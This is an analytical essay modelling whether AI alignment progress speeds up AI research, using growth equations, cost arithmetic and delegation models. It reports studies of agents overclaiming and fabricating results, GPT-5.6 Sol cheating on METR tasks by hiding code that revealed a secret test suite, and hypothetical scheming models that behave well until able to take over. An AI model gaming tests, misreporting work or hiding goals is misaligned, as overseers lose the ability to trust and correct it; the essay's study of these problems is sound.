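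Their definition of narrow capability includes anything that helps to discover better algorithms. If an agent finds more improvements because it reports its failed experiments honestly, that honesty counts as narrow capability and feeds back into the research. Good behaviour that has no effect on the research does not feed back. So premise 3 is true by definition if safety means only what remains after everything useful to research is counted as capability.

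### Letting trust matter

Suppose instead that a laboratory gets less out of its AI when safety lags behind capability, because it has to check more of the work or can't use it. The simplest way to model this is to multiply capability growth by a trust factor:

dC/dt = k · C^a · (S/C)^γ

The new exponent γ (gamma) is the elasticity of capability progress to the ratio of safety to capability. At γ = 0, trust has no effect and the model is the same as the old one. At γ = 0.3, a laboratory whose safety is half its capability makes capability progress 19 percent more slowly than one whose safety equals its capability. The formula should have an upper limit, since nobody can delegate more than all of the work, but this makes no difference while S is below C. The value of γ is assumed here, and whether laboratories hold work back in this way is an empirical question.

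The trust factor, like Burtsev's operational closure, determines what share of a gain survives, but this share falls whenever capability gets ahead of safety.

A gain in safety now lasts, because it speeds up capability research, which in turn speeds up safety research. With a = 1.1 and γ = 0.3, raising S by 10 percent makes capability progress 2.9 percent faster, while raising C by 10 percent makes it 7.9 percent faster. The strict form of premise 3 is therefore false, but an equal percentage gain in capability still speeds up progress more. The safety gain would have the larger effect only if γ were more than half of a, which is 0.55 here. To choose between them, a laboratory would also need to know which 10 percent gain takes fewer resources.

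The trust factor also narrows the gap between the stocks, because it slows capability progress and so gives safety research more time at each level of capability. In this example both stocks start at 1, because the trust factor would prevent any progress if S were 0. If b is 0.8, S reaches 42 by the time C is 100, compared with 35 without the trust factor. If b is 0.5, S reaches 19 rather than 14, and capability progress at that point runs at 61 percent of the speed it would have without the trust factor.

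### When do two stocks accelerate together?

With one stock, progress sustains its own acceleration if the total elasticity is above one. With two, each stock can affect both, so there are four elasticities:

| | If C rises 1 percent | If S rises 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain in C rises by | a − γ | γ |
| Monthly gain in S rises by | b | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticities for any number of stocks into a matrix M. Each entry is the percentage change in the monthly addition to one stock when another rises by 1 percent. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the dominant eigenvalue of M, which they write as ρ(M), is above one.

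The dominant eigenvalue is the combined strength of all the loops. Suppose a = 1.1, b = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, and that C is 1 percent higher and S is 0.775 percent higher. Capability progress is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.775, or 1.03 percent faster, and safety progress is 0.8 percent faster, which is 1.03 × 0.775. Each stock's progress has risen by 1.03 times as much as the stock itself. This multiplier is the eigenvalue, and percentage growth keeps rising because it is above one.

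For the two-stock model, the formula is

ρ(M) = ½ · [(a − γ) + √((a − γ)² + 4γb)]

With a fixed at 1.1, it gives these results:

| γ | b | Dominant eigenvalue | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 1.10 | self-sustaining |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.03 | self-sustaining |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.96 | fades |

When trust has no effect, b makes no difference to the eigenvalue. Capability accelerates in the same way whether safety research is thriving or has stopped. When trust does matter, weak safety research can stop the acceleration of capability. The eigenvalue is above one exactly when

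a − γ · (1 − b) > 1

so with a = 1.1 and γ = 0.3, b has to be above two-thirds. In this case, a laboratory that cares only about capability would still need AI to be good at safety research.

Neither capability nor safety could sustain the acceleration alone. With γ at 0.3, the elasticity of capability progress to capability is 0.8, which is below 1, so progress would fade if safety stayed constant. The acceleration also depends on the feedback loop from capability to safety and back. The same mathematics produces Burtsev's result that an industry can be above the threshold even when no single company is.

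Cunningham and colleagues took their condition from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. These links between sectors can matter a great deal. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and the computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Safety isn't one of them, so their calibration cannot measure any speedup or slowdown that comes from trust.

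The form of the trust factor is a choice too, and a fairly mild one. Cunningham and colleagues use a harsher formula for two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. Applied to capability and safety, it would make usable capability U depend on both:

1/U = 1/C + 1/S

If C is 100 and S is 18, U is about 15. Doubling C raises U to only 16.5, while doubling S raises it to 26.5. In this version, a laboratory whose capability is far ahead of its safety would gain almost nothing from more capability, and safety work would be the fastest way to speed up research. Both formulas are mathematically possible, so evidence is needed to show which is closer to the truth.

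### What the model leaves out

Calendar time didn't affect the earlier result because AI did all the research. But people also do safety work, and they don't speed up when the AI does. Suppose human researchers add safety at a fixed rate of half a unit a month. With a and b equal to one, they contribute 46 units in the 92 months before C reaches 100, on top of the AI's 99. If AI research of both kinds runs twice as fast, the AI still contributes 99 units, but the humans have time to contribute only 23. Faster AI research now reduces safety, especially where people do most of the work, which was Carlsmith's worry. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* extends the point to institutions, which already take years to understand a new technology and work out a response.

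In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a capability stock speeds up its own growth, while a safety stock grows at a constant monthly rate. At full speed, development takes 18 months, and capability passes the halfway mark only after about 15. By then the laboratory has built up roughly five-sixths of its safety knowledge, but three-quarters of the danger is still to come. In one variation, stronger models make safety research three times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, so b is still below a. Both scenarios rest on assumptions, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

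The two-stock model also overstates safety progress. The exponent a accounts for capability improvements getting harder to find, but the second equation does not do the same for safety improvements. If safety research slows with the square root of existing safety knowledge, S reaches 28 rather than 99 when a and b are both one. In the version with trust, the same change lowers the eigenvalue from 1.03 to 0.96, so progress fades instead of sustaining its own acceleration. Old safety knowledge may also stop applying to new systems. If every 1 percent rise in capability makes 1 percent of that knowledge obsolete, S reaches 50 instead of 99.

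S is also hard to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that comparing the growth of capability with the growth of control requires fixed scales that can be compared with each other, and that a widening gap in a formula isn't evidence of a widening gap in the world. For example, squaring every safety score would turn the 18 into 324, well above capability's 99. If each unit of S halved the risk, 18 units would cut it by a factor of about 260,000, which might be enough. The comparison is meaningful only once S is tied to an outcome, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which measures safety knowledge in terms of the monthly risk of catastrophe.

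The test for self-sustaining acceleration depends less on how safety is scored. Squaring the safety scores would change the individual elasticities, but not whether the eigenvalue is above one. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about capability, where the choice of score affects the elasticities but not their product around the loop. The effect of safety on research speed is therefore easier to study than the size of the gap.

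Researchers can also compare a and b without a scale for safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that nobody knows whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and it recommends that companies find out. Companies could easily survey their staff, though the last section gave reasons to distrust workers' estimates of their own speed. Randomised trials that compare human and AI performance on both kinds of research would take much more effort, and they would still need a way to tell good safety research from bad, which is hard if the systems under study hide their misbehaviour.

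## Do reliable and honest agents speed up research?

The main reply to premise 3 is that an aligned agent gets more research done. It may be more reliable, completing more of the work people give it, or more honest about which parts it failed to complete. Reliability and honesty save money in different ways, and simple arithmetic shows how much each saves.

### What errors and checks cost

A research task is a chain of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and any error spoils the result. The agent succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of its attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 82 percent. Agents can also catch their own errors. If the 95 percent agent repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate rises from 36 to 60 percent.

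METR rates AI systems by their 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every hour of work, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 3.6 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about ten minutes. Real tasks differ in more than length, so the true gaps may be wider or narrower. But a researcher who wants to use results without checking them needs a success rate closer to 99 percent than to 50 percent.

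Most laboratories have to check an agent's results. Suppose each run costs $10 and each human check costs $200. If the agent succeeds 36 percent of the time, a usable result takes an average of 2.8 runs and 2.8 checks, which cost $583. At 82 percent success, the average cost falls to $256. If the agent still succeeds only 36 percent of the time but truthfully flags every failure, the laboratory needs to check only the successes. It then pays for an average of 2.8 runs and one check, or $228, which is less than it would pay with an agent that succeeds 82 percent of the time but doesn't flag its failures.

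| Success rate | Share of failures the agent flags | Cost of a usable result |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | none | 583 |
| 36% | half | 406 |
| 36% | all | 228 |
| 82% | none | 256 |
| 82% | all | 212 |

With these prices, an honest agent that fails nearly two-thirds of the time is a better buy than an agent that fails 18 percent of the time and never admits it. If *v* is the cost of a check and *p* the success rate, full honesty saves

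v × (1/p − 1)

on each usable result, because 1/p − 1 is the number of failures per success. Honesty is therefore worth most when checks are expensive and failures are common. If an automatic test does the checking for 1 instead of 200, flags reduce the cost only from 30.6 to 28.8. In formal mathematics, where a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a proof) can check the work, it hardly matters whether the agent is honest.

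An overcautious agent also keeps the cost of a usable result fairly low. If the 36 percent agent flags all of its failures and mistakenly flags a quarter of its successes, a usable result costs 237. The calculation assumes that a check catches every failure, so it leaves out the large damage done when a false result gets through and later projects build on it.

### How often do agents misreport their work?

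*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the flagging rate in this calculation. The study gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. All the files fitted into the models' context windows. In 68 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have finished 53 percent of the time, didn't mention the gap 27 percent of the time, and admitted it in the remaining one in five.

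If a complete review counts as a success, a usable result costs about 571 at these rates and the prices above. It would cost 231 if the agents had admitted every gap. The prices are invented, and Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to make thorough reading tedious, so the rates don't apply to all work. Still, current agents are much closer to the top of the table than to the row where agents flag every failure.

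The false reports also hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted gaps in their review missed 77 percent, but their users knew that someone had to look again.

Scientific papers by AI agents have similar problems. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents then attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers,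 GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

The agents had received all the conditions in advance, so they knew every number had to match a log. But the check was strict, since a single fault was enough to fail a paper. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model that came out best. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a judge from another company. Twice as many passed, but the ranking of the companies whose models wrote them stayed the same.

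Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, so an automatic search for the number would miss most of these errors. The team wrote a program that also tests whether the surrounding text matches the source. It was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of all claims. A tool like this reduces the work of checking but does not eliminate it.

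Having another AI do the checking would be cheaper. However, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that AI judges tend to accept the same signs of success that mislead people, such as a confident closing message or a long series of actions. On a set of tasks in personal apps, agents that gave an explicit completion signal claimed success in 76 percent of their failures. The best AI judge on these tasks scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

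Published systems are also often difficult for outsiders to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that code was available for 83 percent of them. The random seeds or execution records that a reader needs to reproduce a run were available for only 38 percent, and a method for checking that a result was new was reported for the same share. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. In older systems, such as the robot scientists that ran yeast experiments two decades ago, each claim came with a machine-readable record of its origin.

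False gains can also slow capability research directly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Undoing the selection removed most of the claimed improvement. A laboratory that built such an improvement into its next model would gain little and might not notice for some time.

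### An agent too dishonest to measure

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a secret test suite. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

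| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It had earlier estimated 162 minutes for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

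The lowest and highest figures roughly bound what the model could do if it never cheated, since it would solve some of the tasks on which it cheated and fail others. Its true horizon could be far above 11.3 hours, in which case cheating wastes a lot of ability. But METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the model often cheated on tasks it could not have solved honestly. Stopping the cheating would then add few successes and would mainly help people tell which successes were real.

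That benefit matters for research because a laboratory has to know whether its latest change made a model better. A laboratory that counted the cheating as success would overestimate the length of task it could hand over by a factor of more than 20. It might also train its next model to cheat better. METR published these findings with OpenAI's permission and reports that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

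### Honest reports of poor research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do good research when they report it fairly. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

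The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the human authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, many of them close to the human authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. Neither agent restarted from scratch, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

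Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempts to fake success. The agents gave up their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead. Subagents, which are copies that an agent starts to do part of its work, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five because it had instructions to check. But the research was still not good, since the success rate in the cost calculation was zero and flagging problems could not produce a usable result.

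Even so, honesty could have saved the authors time. An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in more than a dozen rounds, which the agents reported with their submissions. An author who trusted the reviewer could have skipped both papers. The logs also showed an unhelpful kind of honesty. When a reviewer found a serious flaw, the agents usually added a caveat and narrowed the claim instead of running a better experiment.

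Failure to follow instructions did more obvious damage. The agents were supposed to explore widely before settling on an approach, but in the personas project the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions as the projects grew longer.

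Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but laboratories have since released stronger models than either model tested. The study doesn't show how much of AI research depends on open-ended questions like the two in these papers. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents with poor judgment can still contribute a lot.

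### Does catching cheaters limit AI progress?

Research is hard to evaluate, so an automated researcher has many ways to satisfy an evaluation without doing good work. In *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, Kim predicts that the first misaligned automated researchers will try to deceive their evaluators, "get caught relatively easily" and then prove useless. Automated research can't take off until someone aligns them, so Kim concludes that practical alignment work speeds up AI progress. Kim would even welcome a long failure to align automated researchers because it would give society more time to prepare.

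In the cost calculation, an agent becomes useless in this sense when a usable result from it costs more than hiring a person. Suppose a person could do the task for 400. An agent that succeeds 36 percent of the time and flags none of its failures costs 583 per usable result, so the laboratory hires the person. If the same agent flags all of its failures, it costs 228, and the laboratory uses it instead. In this case, an alignment gain alone decides whether AI does the research. But if the person costs 1,000, the laboratory uses the agent either way, and honesty only makes it cheaper.

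The evidence so far mostly resembles the second case. The companies that build agents use them daily even though the agents misreport their work, and Anthropic's pace has still roughly doubled. Researchers tolerate the agents' faults and lose some time to them. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, gives an example. Several agents had worked on ways to raise a score, and another agent was combining their approaches. It didn't point out that one approach was openly cheating, so its user spent time merging and tuning something worthless. When asked, the agent immediately identified the cheating.

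Kim's argument also depends on the laboratory catching the deception. Otherwise, the agent looks productive and stays in use, and its false results slow research later. Detection may not be easy, at least for work without a clear test, since the AI judges accepted confidently presented failures. According to Redwood Research, AI runs that involve cheating tend to come with more impressive reports, so the work can look better while accomplishing less.

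Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, starts from the same point but reaches a more cautious conclusion. Companies have strong reasons to solve the problems in evaluating research, because those problems also hold back automated capability work. But mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment, and the solutions could arrive too late if progress is very fast.

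### Is reliability a capability?

The strongest objection to all this evidence is that it may have little to do with alignment. A system that makes fewer mistakes is more capable, and if that capability is what speeds up research, the evidence does not refute premise 3.

The objection is right about part of the arithmetic. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent per step usually takes more skill, so the fall from 583 to 256 is mostly a capability gain. The fall from 583 to 228 is different because the agent succeeds as often as before and only its reports change. A useful test for telling the two cases apart is whether the agent already has the ability or information it needs but fails to use it as its developers intend.

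By this test, much of the misreporting is an alignment failure. When an agent claimed to have read all the files, it had access to a record of which ones it had opened. Smyth and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models within the Claude and GPT families and found that the stronger models gave misleading reports of incomplete reviews as often as the weaker ones. Redwood Research found that agents usually admit that a task is unfinished when asked directly.

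*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models in 33 situations where the only honest response was to say that the task was impossible. In one, the data file had column headings but no data. Across the scenarios with missing data, all seven models made up data. When the researchers removed the parts of the instructions that pressed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 percent. The models were no more capable and made up data just as often, but they now usually disclosed it. In another scenario, Google's Gemini noted in its code a way to address the flaw in its planned analysis, dismissed it and reported the flawed result as a finding.

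Other cases are harder to classify. An agent that copies a number from the wrong experiment may be careless, or it may have learned that nobody checks. An agent also needs skill to recognise the failures it should flag. Kirgis and colleagues report that current models are still poor at judging whether they have succeeded, even though they succeed more often than before. In the earlier example, a perfectly sincere agent that recognises only half of its failures costs 406, and only getting better at recognising them would bring this down to 228. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which agents found the right answer to a physics problem but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. It reports a proposal to measure correct results, correct explanations and honesty separately.

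Some reliability comes from how the work is organised rather than from the model's skill or alignment. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran the same model through two versions of a social science project, 100 times each. In one version, the model handled every stage on its own. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and people approved the question, the method and the final paper. Critical failures fell from 72 to 16 percent of runs. People could also refuse to approve a bad run, so part of the improvement came from stopping failures rather than preventing them. A laboratory can therefore get some of the benefits of an aligned agent by organising the work better, although this takes human time.

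Fixing these faults makes research faster no matter who does it, which is enough to refute the strict form of premise 3. But safety teams may not be responsible for the speed-up, since companies lose money when their agents oversell and capability teams therefore have a strong reason to fix the problem. Redwood Research thought the faults it described were about 70 percent likely to be greatly reduced within a year. It was much less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to judge, where companies can't easily tell good results from bad and have less incentive to improve them. GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes out of 15 fit this expectation of progress, but the improvement could be in skill or in honesty.

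Alignment includes several properties, and they affect research output to different degrees.

| Property | How it could speed up research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Less work to repeat | Kirgis and colleagues' agents cut their exploration short |
| Truthful reporting | Fewer wasted checks | Smyth and colleagues found that one in five incomplete reviews admitted the gap |
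| Solving the task instead of gaming the score | Real gains are easier to tell from false ones | METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20 |
| Good conduct when unobserved | Spot checks can replace full checks | No direct measurement |

Good conduct when unobserved is the least certain of these, but it can save a lot of checking. If an agent works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, a laboratory can check ten results out of a hundred and estimate how many of the others are wrong. At the earlier prices, that costs 2,000 instead of 20,000. If the agent takes care only when it expects a check, the laboratory learns nothing about the other ninety results from the ten it checked.

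But an agent can behave badly in ways that don't affect its research. Suppose a system has a hidden goal and does excellent, honest research for years because it wants to stay in use until it can act on that goal. Aligning it would make the world much safer but wouldn't speed up the research. Commercial pressure wouldn't help, because the hidden goal doesn't slow the work, and it could even make the problem worse. Redwood Research argues that companies keep the training methods whose models behave well in use, and a scheming model would behave well in use. METR has a related concern that future models with fewer visible faults may only have learned to hide them. For this part of alignment, premise 3 may be almost exactly true, unless laboratories hand over less work to systems they suspect of having hidden goals.

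## Does alignment progress let laboratories delegate more?

A laboratory that suspects its AI of having hidden goals can give it less to do. For example, it can bar the AI from starting large training runs or have a person approve every change to the code. If the AI would have done that work well, the laboratory loses research. This is trust-limited delegation, in which laboratories hand over less work than the AI could do because they cannot rely on it. Better alignment could then speed up research without improving any single result, because laboratories would let the AI do more.

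An AI's capability and the laboratory's trust in it both limit the share of research that the laboratory delegates. If the AI could do 40 percent of the tasks but the laboratory trusted it with only 20 percent, more trust could double the AI's share. If the laboratory already trusted it with 60 percent, more trust would add nothing until the AI became more capable. So this reply to premise 3 works only where trust is the tighter limit.

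### Is trust the last bottleneck?

Davidson (2023) guesses, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and that automating 40 percent would make it about 1.8 times as fast. If so, a laboratory that could delegate 40 percent of these tasks but felt safe delegating only 20 percent would lose more than a quarter of its potential speed.

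Davidson's forecasts are about when AI "could readily" do a task, whether or not anyone lets it. Across the whole economy, he expected use to lag well behind ability. If AI is aligned, it might go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but businesses might take about ten years to hand most of them over. He attributed the lag partly to caution, along with the usual delays in adopting technology and resistance from workers who stand to lose their jobs. He expected almost no lag inside AI research, where regulation is lighter and laboratories have more to gain from using their own systems.

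A reader of the report found this confusing. The reader thought people would have to trust AI a great deal to give it nearly all of AI research, and that as AI improves, its remaining shortfall is increasingly in producing work that nobody feels the need to review. The reader asked whether a laboratory that had solved this problem for systems just short of human level wouldn't already have made automated alignment research possible. On this view, capability research can't be fully automated long before alignment research, because both require the same trust.

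Davidson agreed that checking and trusting the AI's work may be the last human task, and that a lack of trust could plausibly delay full automation. But he saw several ways to avoid that delay without automating alignment research. Human researchers could do the alignment work themselves. A laboratory could also trust the results without believing that its AIs are aligned. For example, it could divide research into narrow tasks for tools that don't pursue goals, have different AIs check each other's work for signs of deception, or train a system against so many staged opportunities to deceive that it would suspect any real one of being a test. Davidson still thought confidence in the AIs' alignment was a better and more likely source of trust than these methods. A laboratory might also automate its research without trusting its AIs, or because they had deceived it into trusting them.

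Most of these alternatives don't support premise 3 in its broad form. Checking for deception and limiting what each system can do are safety research, even if they don't change the systems' goals. If progress in them lets a laboratory delegate more, safety gains are speeding up research. Only the last alternative, delegation without justified trust, lets a laboratory delegate more without progress in safety.

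The alternatives also have weaknesses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that people can combine correct individual results into an overconfident judgment about safety, which is a problem for delegating narrow tasks. It also notes that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make similar mistakes, which is a problem for having them check each other's work. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors would together miss only 1 percent if their mistakes were independent, but still 10 percent if they had exactly the same blind spots.

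Another commenter pointed out that a good track record can be misleading. If AIs do excellent work while they wait for a chance to take over, full automation will look like a success until it fails, and anyone who objects in the meantime will seem paranoid.

### From evidence of alignment to more research

The channel from alignment to research output has three steps:

1. Safety researchers find evidence that a system behaves as intended, including when it doesn't expect anyone to check.
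2. The laboratory gives the system wider permissions and reviews less of its work.
3. Each person can then supervise more AI work, so the laboratory gets more research per human hour.

Suppose a person spends half an hour setting up each task, one hour stepping in when the agent gets stuck, and one hour reviewing the result. The table shows how many results that person can supervise in a 40-hour week.

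| Change | Human hours per result | Results per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 16 |
| Review one result in five | 1.7 | 24 |
| Also step in half as much | 1.2 | 33 |
| No review and no stepping in | 0.5 | 80 |

Better evidence of alignment can justify moving to the second row, which increases the number of results per week by almost half. Reviewing nothing at all would add only three more results a week, because the agent would still get stuck, and how often that happens depends mostly on its skill. As agents become more skilled, review takes up a larger share of the remaining human time, so each cut in review increases output more. If the agent never got stuck, reviewing one result in five instead of all of them would raise the weekly total from 27 to 57.

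The laboratory delegates based on evidence of alignment, so a scheming system that passes the tests gets new permissions, while a well-aligned system doesn't if nobody can tell that it is well aligned. Through this channel, work on detecting misalignment may therefore speed up AI research more than work on preventing it. Reducing human review can also raise operational closure, the share of potential gains that reach the next system, but only if the review was holding back good results rather than stopping bad ones.

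### A model of when people check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the second step from the point of view of a single worker. The worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and chooses how much effort to put into checking the AI's output. If a check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. The chance that the task ends in success is

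(1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

where d is the probability of delegating, p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, s is the checking effort, and φ(s) is the chance that this effort catches an error. The three terms stand for success by hand, success by the AI, and success after the worker corrects the AI.

The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the delegation rate d, so the best choice is to delegate either always or never. The worker therefore does the work by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. A tiny change in the AI or the worker can cause a sudden switch between these.

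One of these switches makes results worse. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer. Suppose the worker can't spot any of the AI's errors, and doing the task takes 1 point of effort. Delegating would save that effort but lose the worker an expected 1.4 points from the lower success rate, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70 percent, delegating loses only 0.7 points, so the worker delegates everything and checks nothing. The AI has improved, but the success rate of the finished work has fallen from 75 to 70 percent. The employer loses an expected 1.3 points from that drop and recovers only 0.3 from the worker's lighter load.

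Better checking can have a similar effect. With the AI at 65 percent, the same worker suddenly switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything once checking skill reaches a certain level. At that level, the worker catches about 35 percent of the AI's errors, and the success rate falls slightly, to 74 percent. Results improve only if checking skill rises further. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI helps good checkers most and can make work worse where the checkers are weak, even though everyone acts rationally.

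The model covers ordinary errors rather than alignment, but alignment could affect it in two ways. An agent that does what it was asked raises p_a, and an agent that points out its own doubts makes errors easier to catch. Either improvement might have no effect on how a person works for a long time and then change it completely. In the two-stock model, by contrast, the trust factor changes research speed by the same percentage for every 1 percent gain in safety relative to capability. That may still be a fair approximation for a whole laboratory, since different people would switch at different times. Huang and colleagues also find that the switch becomes gradual if delegating more of a task becomes increasingly burdensome.

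In this model, a worker who overestimates the AI delegates more and produces worse results, so misleading evidence of alignment can be worse than none. Paying people for visible checking makes them check in more situations, at the employer's expense.

Huang and colleagues use records of diagnoses by 33 clinicians to show how their model could be applied to real data. One clinician agreed with the experts on 17 of 38 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone agreed on 14. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time and, according to the model, caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present the exercise as a test of their model.

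### Does approval become a formality?

The channel depends on people withholding approval when they should. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find the mistakes of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, people could watch the agent, edit its plan and take over at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the assigned tasks gave a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

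The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A better-organized report can therefore speed up approval without making it more reliable, and the laboratory may mistake the faster approval for progress in oversight.

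Each study had only twelve participants, and results from shopping for pizza may not carry over to AI research. Researchers know their field and have more to lose from a wrong result, but research results are also much harder to check than a shopping cart. UK AISI expects training to make the problem worse. If people's judgments decide which outputs an agent learns to produce, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that don't look like human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't evaluate.

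The volume of code adds to the pressure on reviewers. In a July 2026 paper, He and colleagues describe AI writing code faster than people can review it. A laboratory can then either let the code wait for review, which limits the pace of research, or let people approve code they have barely read.

If approval is only a formality, the laboratory has in effect already delegated the work, so better alignment can't lead it to delegate more. Better alignment can still prevent mistakes, as the last section described. Premise 3 is therefore closer to being true of careless laboratories than of careful ones.

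### What laboratories hand over, and why

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's research and development by how independently Claude does it. It is the source of the estimate that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index records how the work was done, but not whether Claude's independence was limited by its ability or by people's trust in it. The rise since March could have happened because Claude became more skilled, because managers trusted it more, or because they felt they had no time to supervise it.

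OpenAI's figures suggest that agents' ability still matters a great deal. Over half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. If people mostly intervened because agents were stuck, more trust would not have helped, and leaving the agents alone would have turned some of those successes into failures. If they were mostly approving the next step, lack of trust was the limit. A breakdown of the reasons for intervention would be one of the most direct tests of whether alignment progress lets laboratories delegate more.

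A clearer case of distrust came in July 2026, when OpenAI withdrew a model designed for long tasks and later brought it back under monitoring. This was trust-limited delegation, because the company gave up work that the model could do. Monitoring then helped make the model acceptable to use again, so a safety gain led to more delegation, although monitoring doesn't itself make a model better aligned. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 also suggest that safety concerns can outweigh the wish to move fast.

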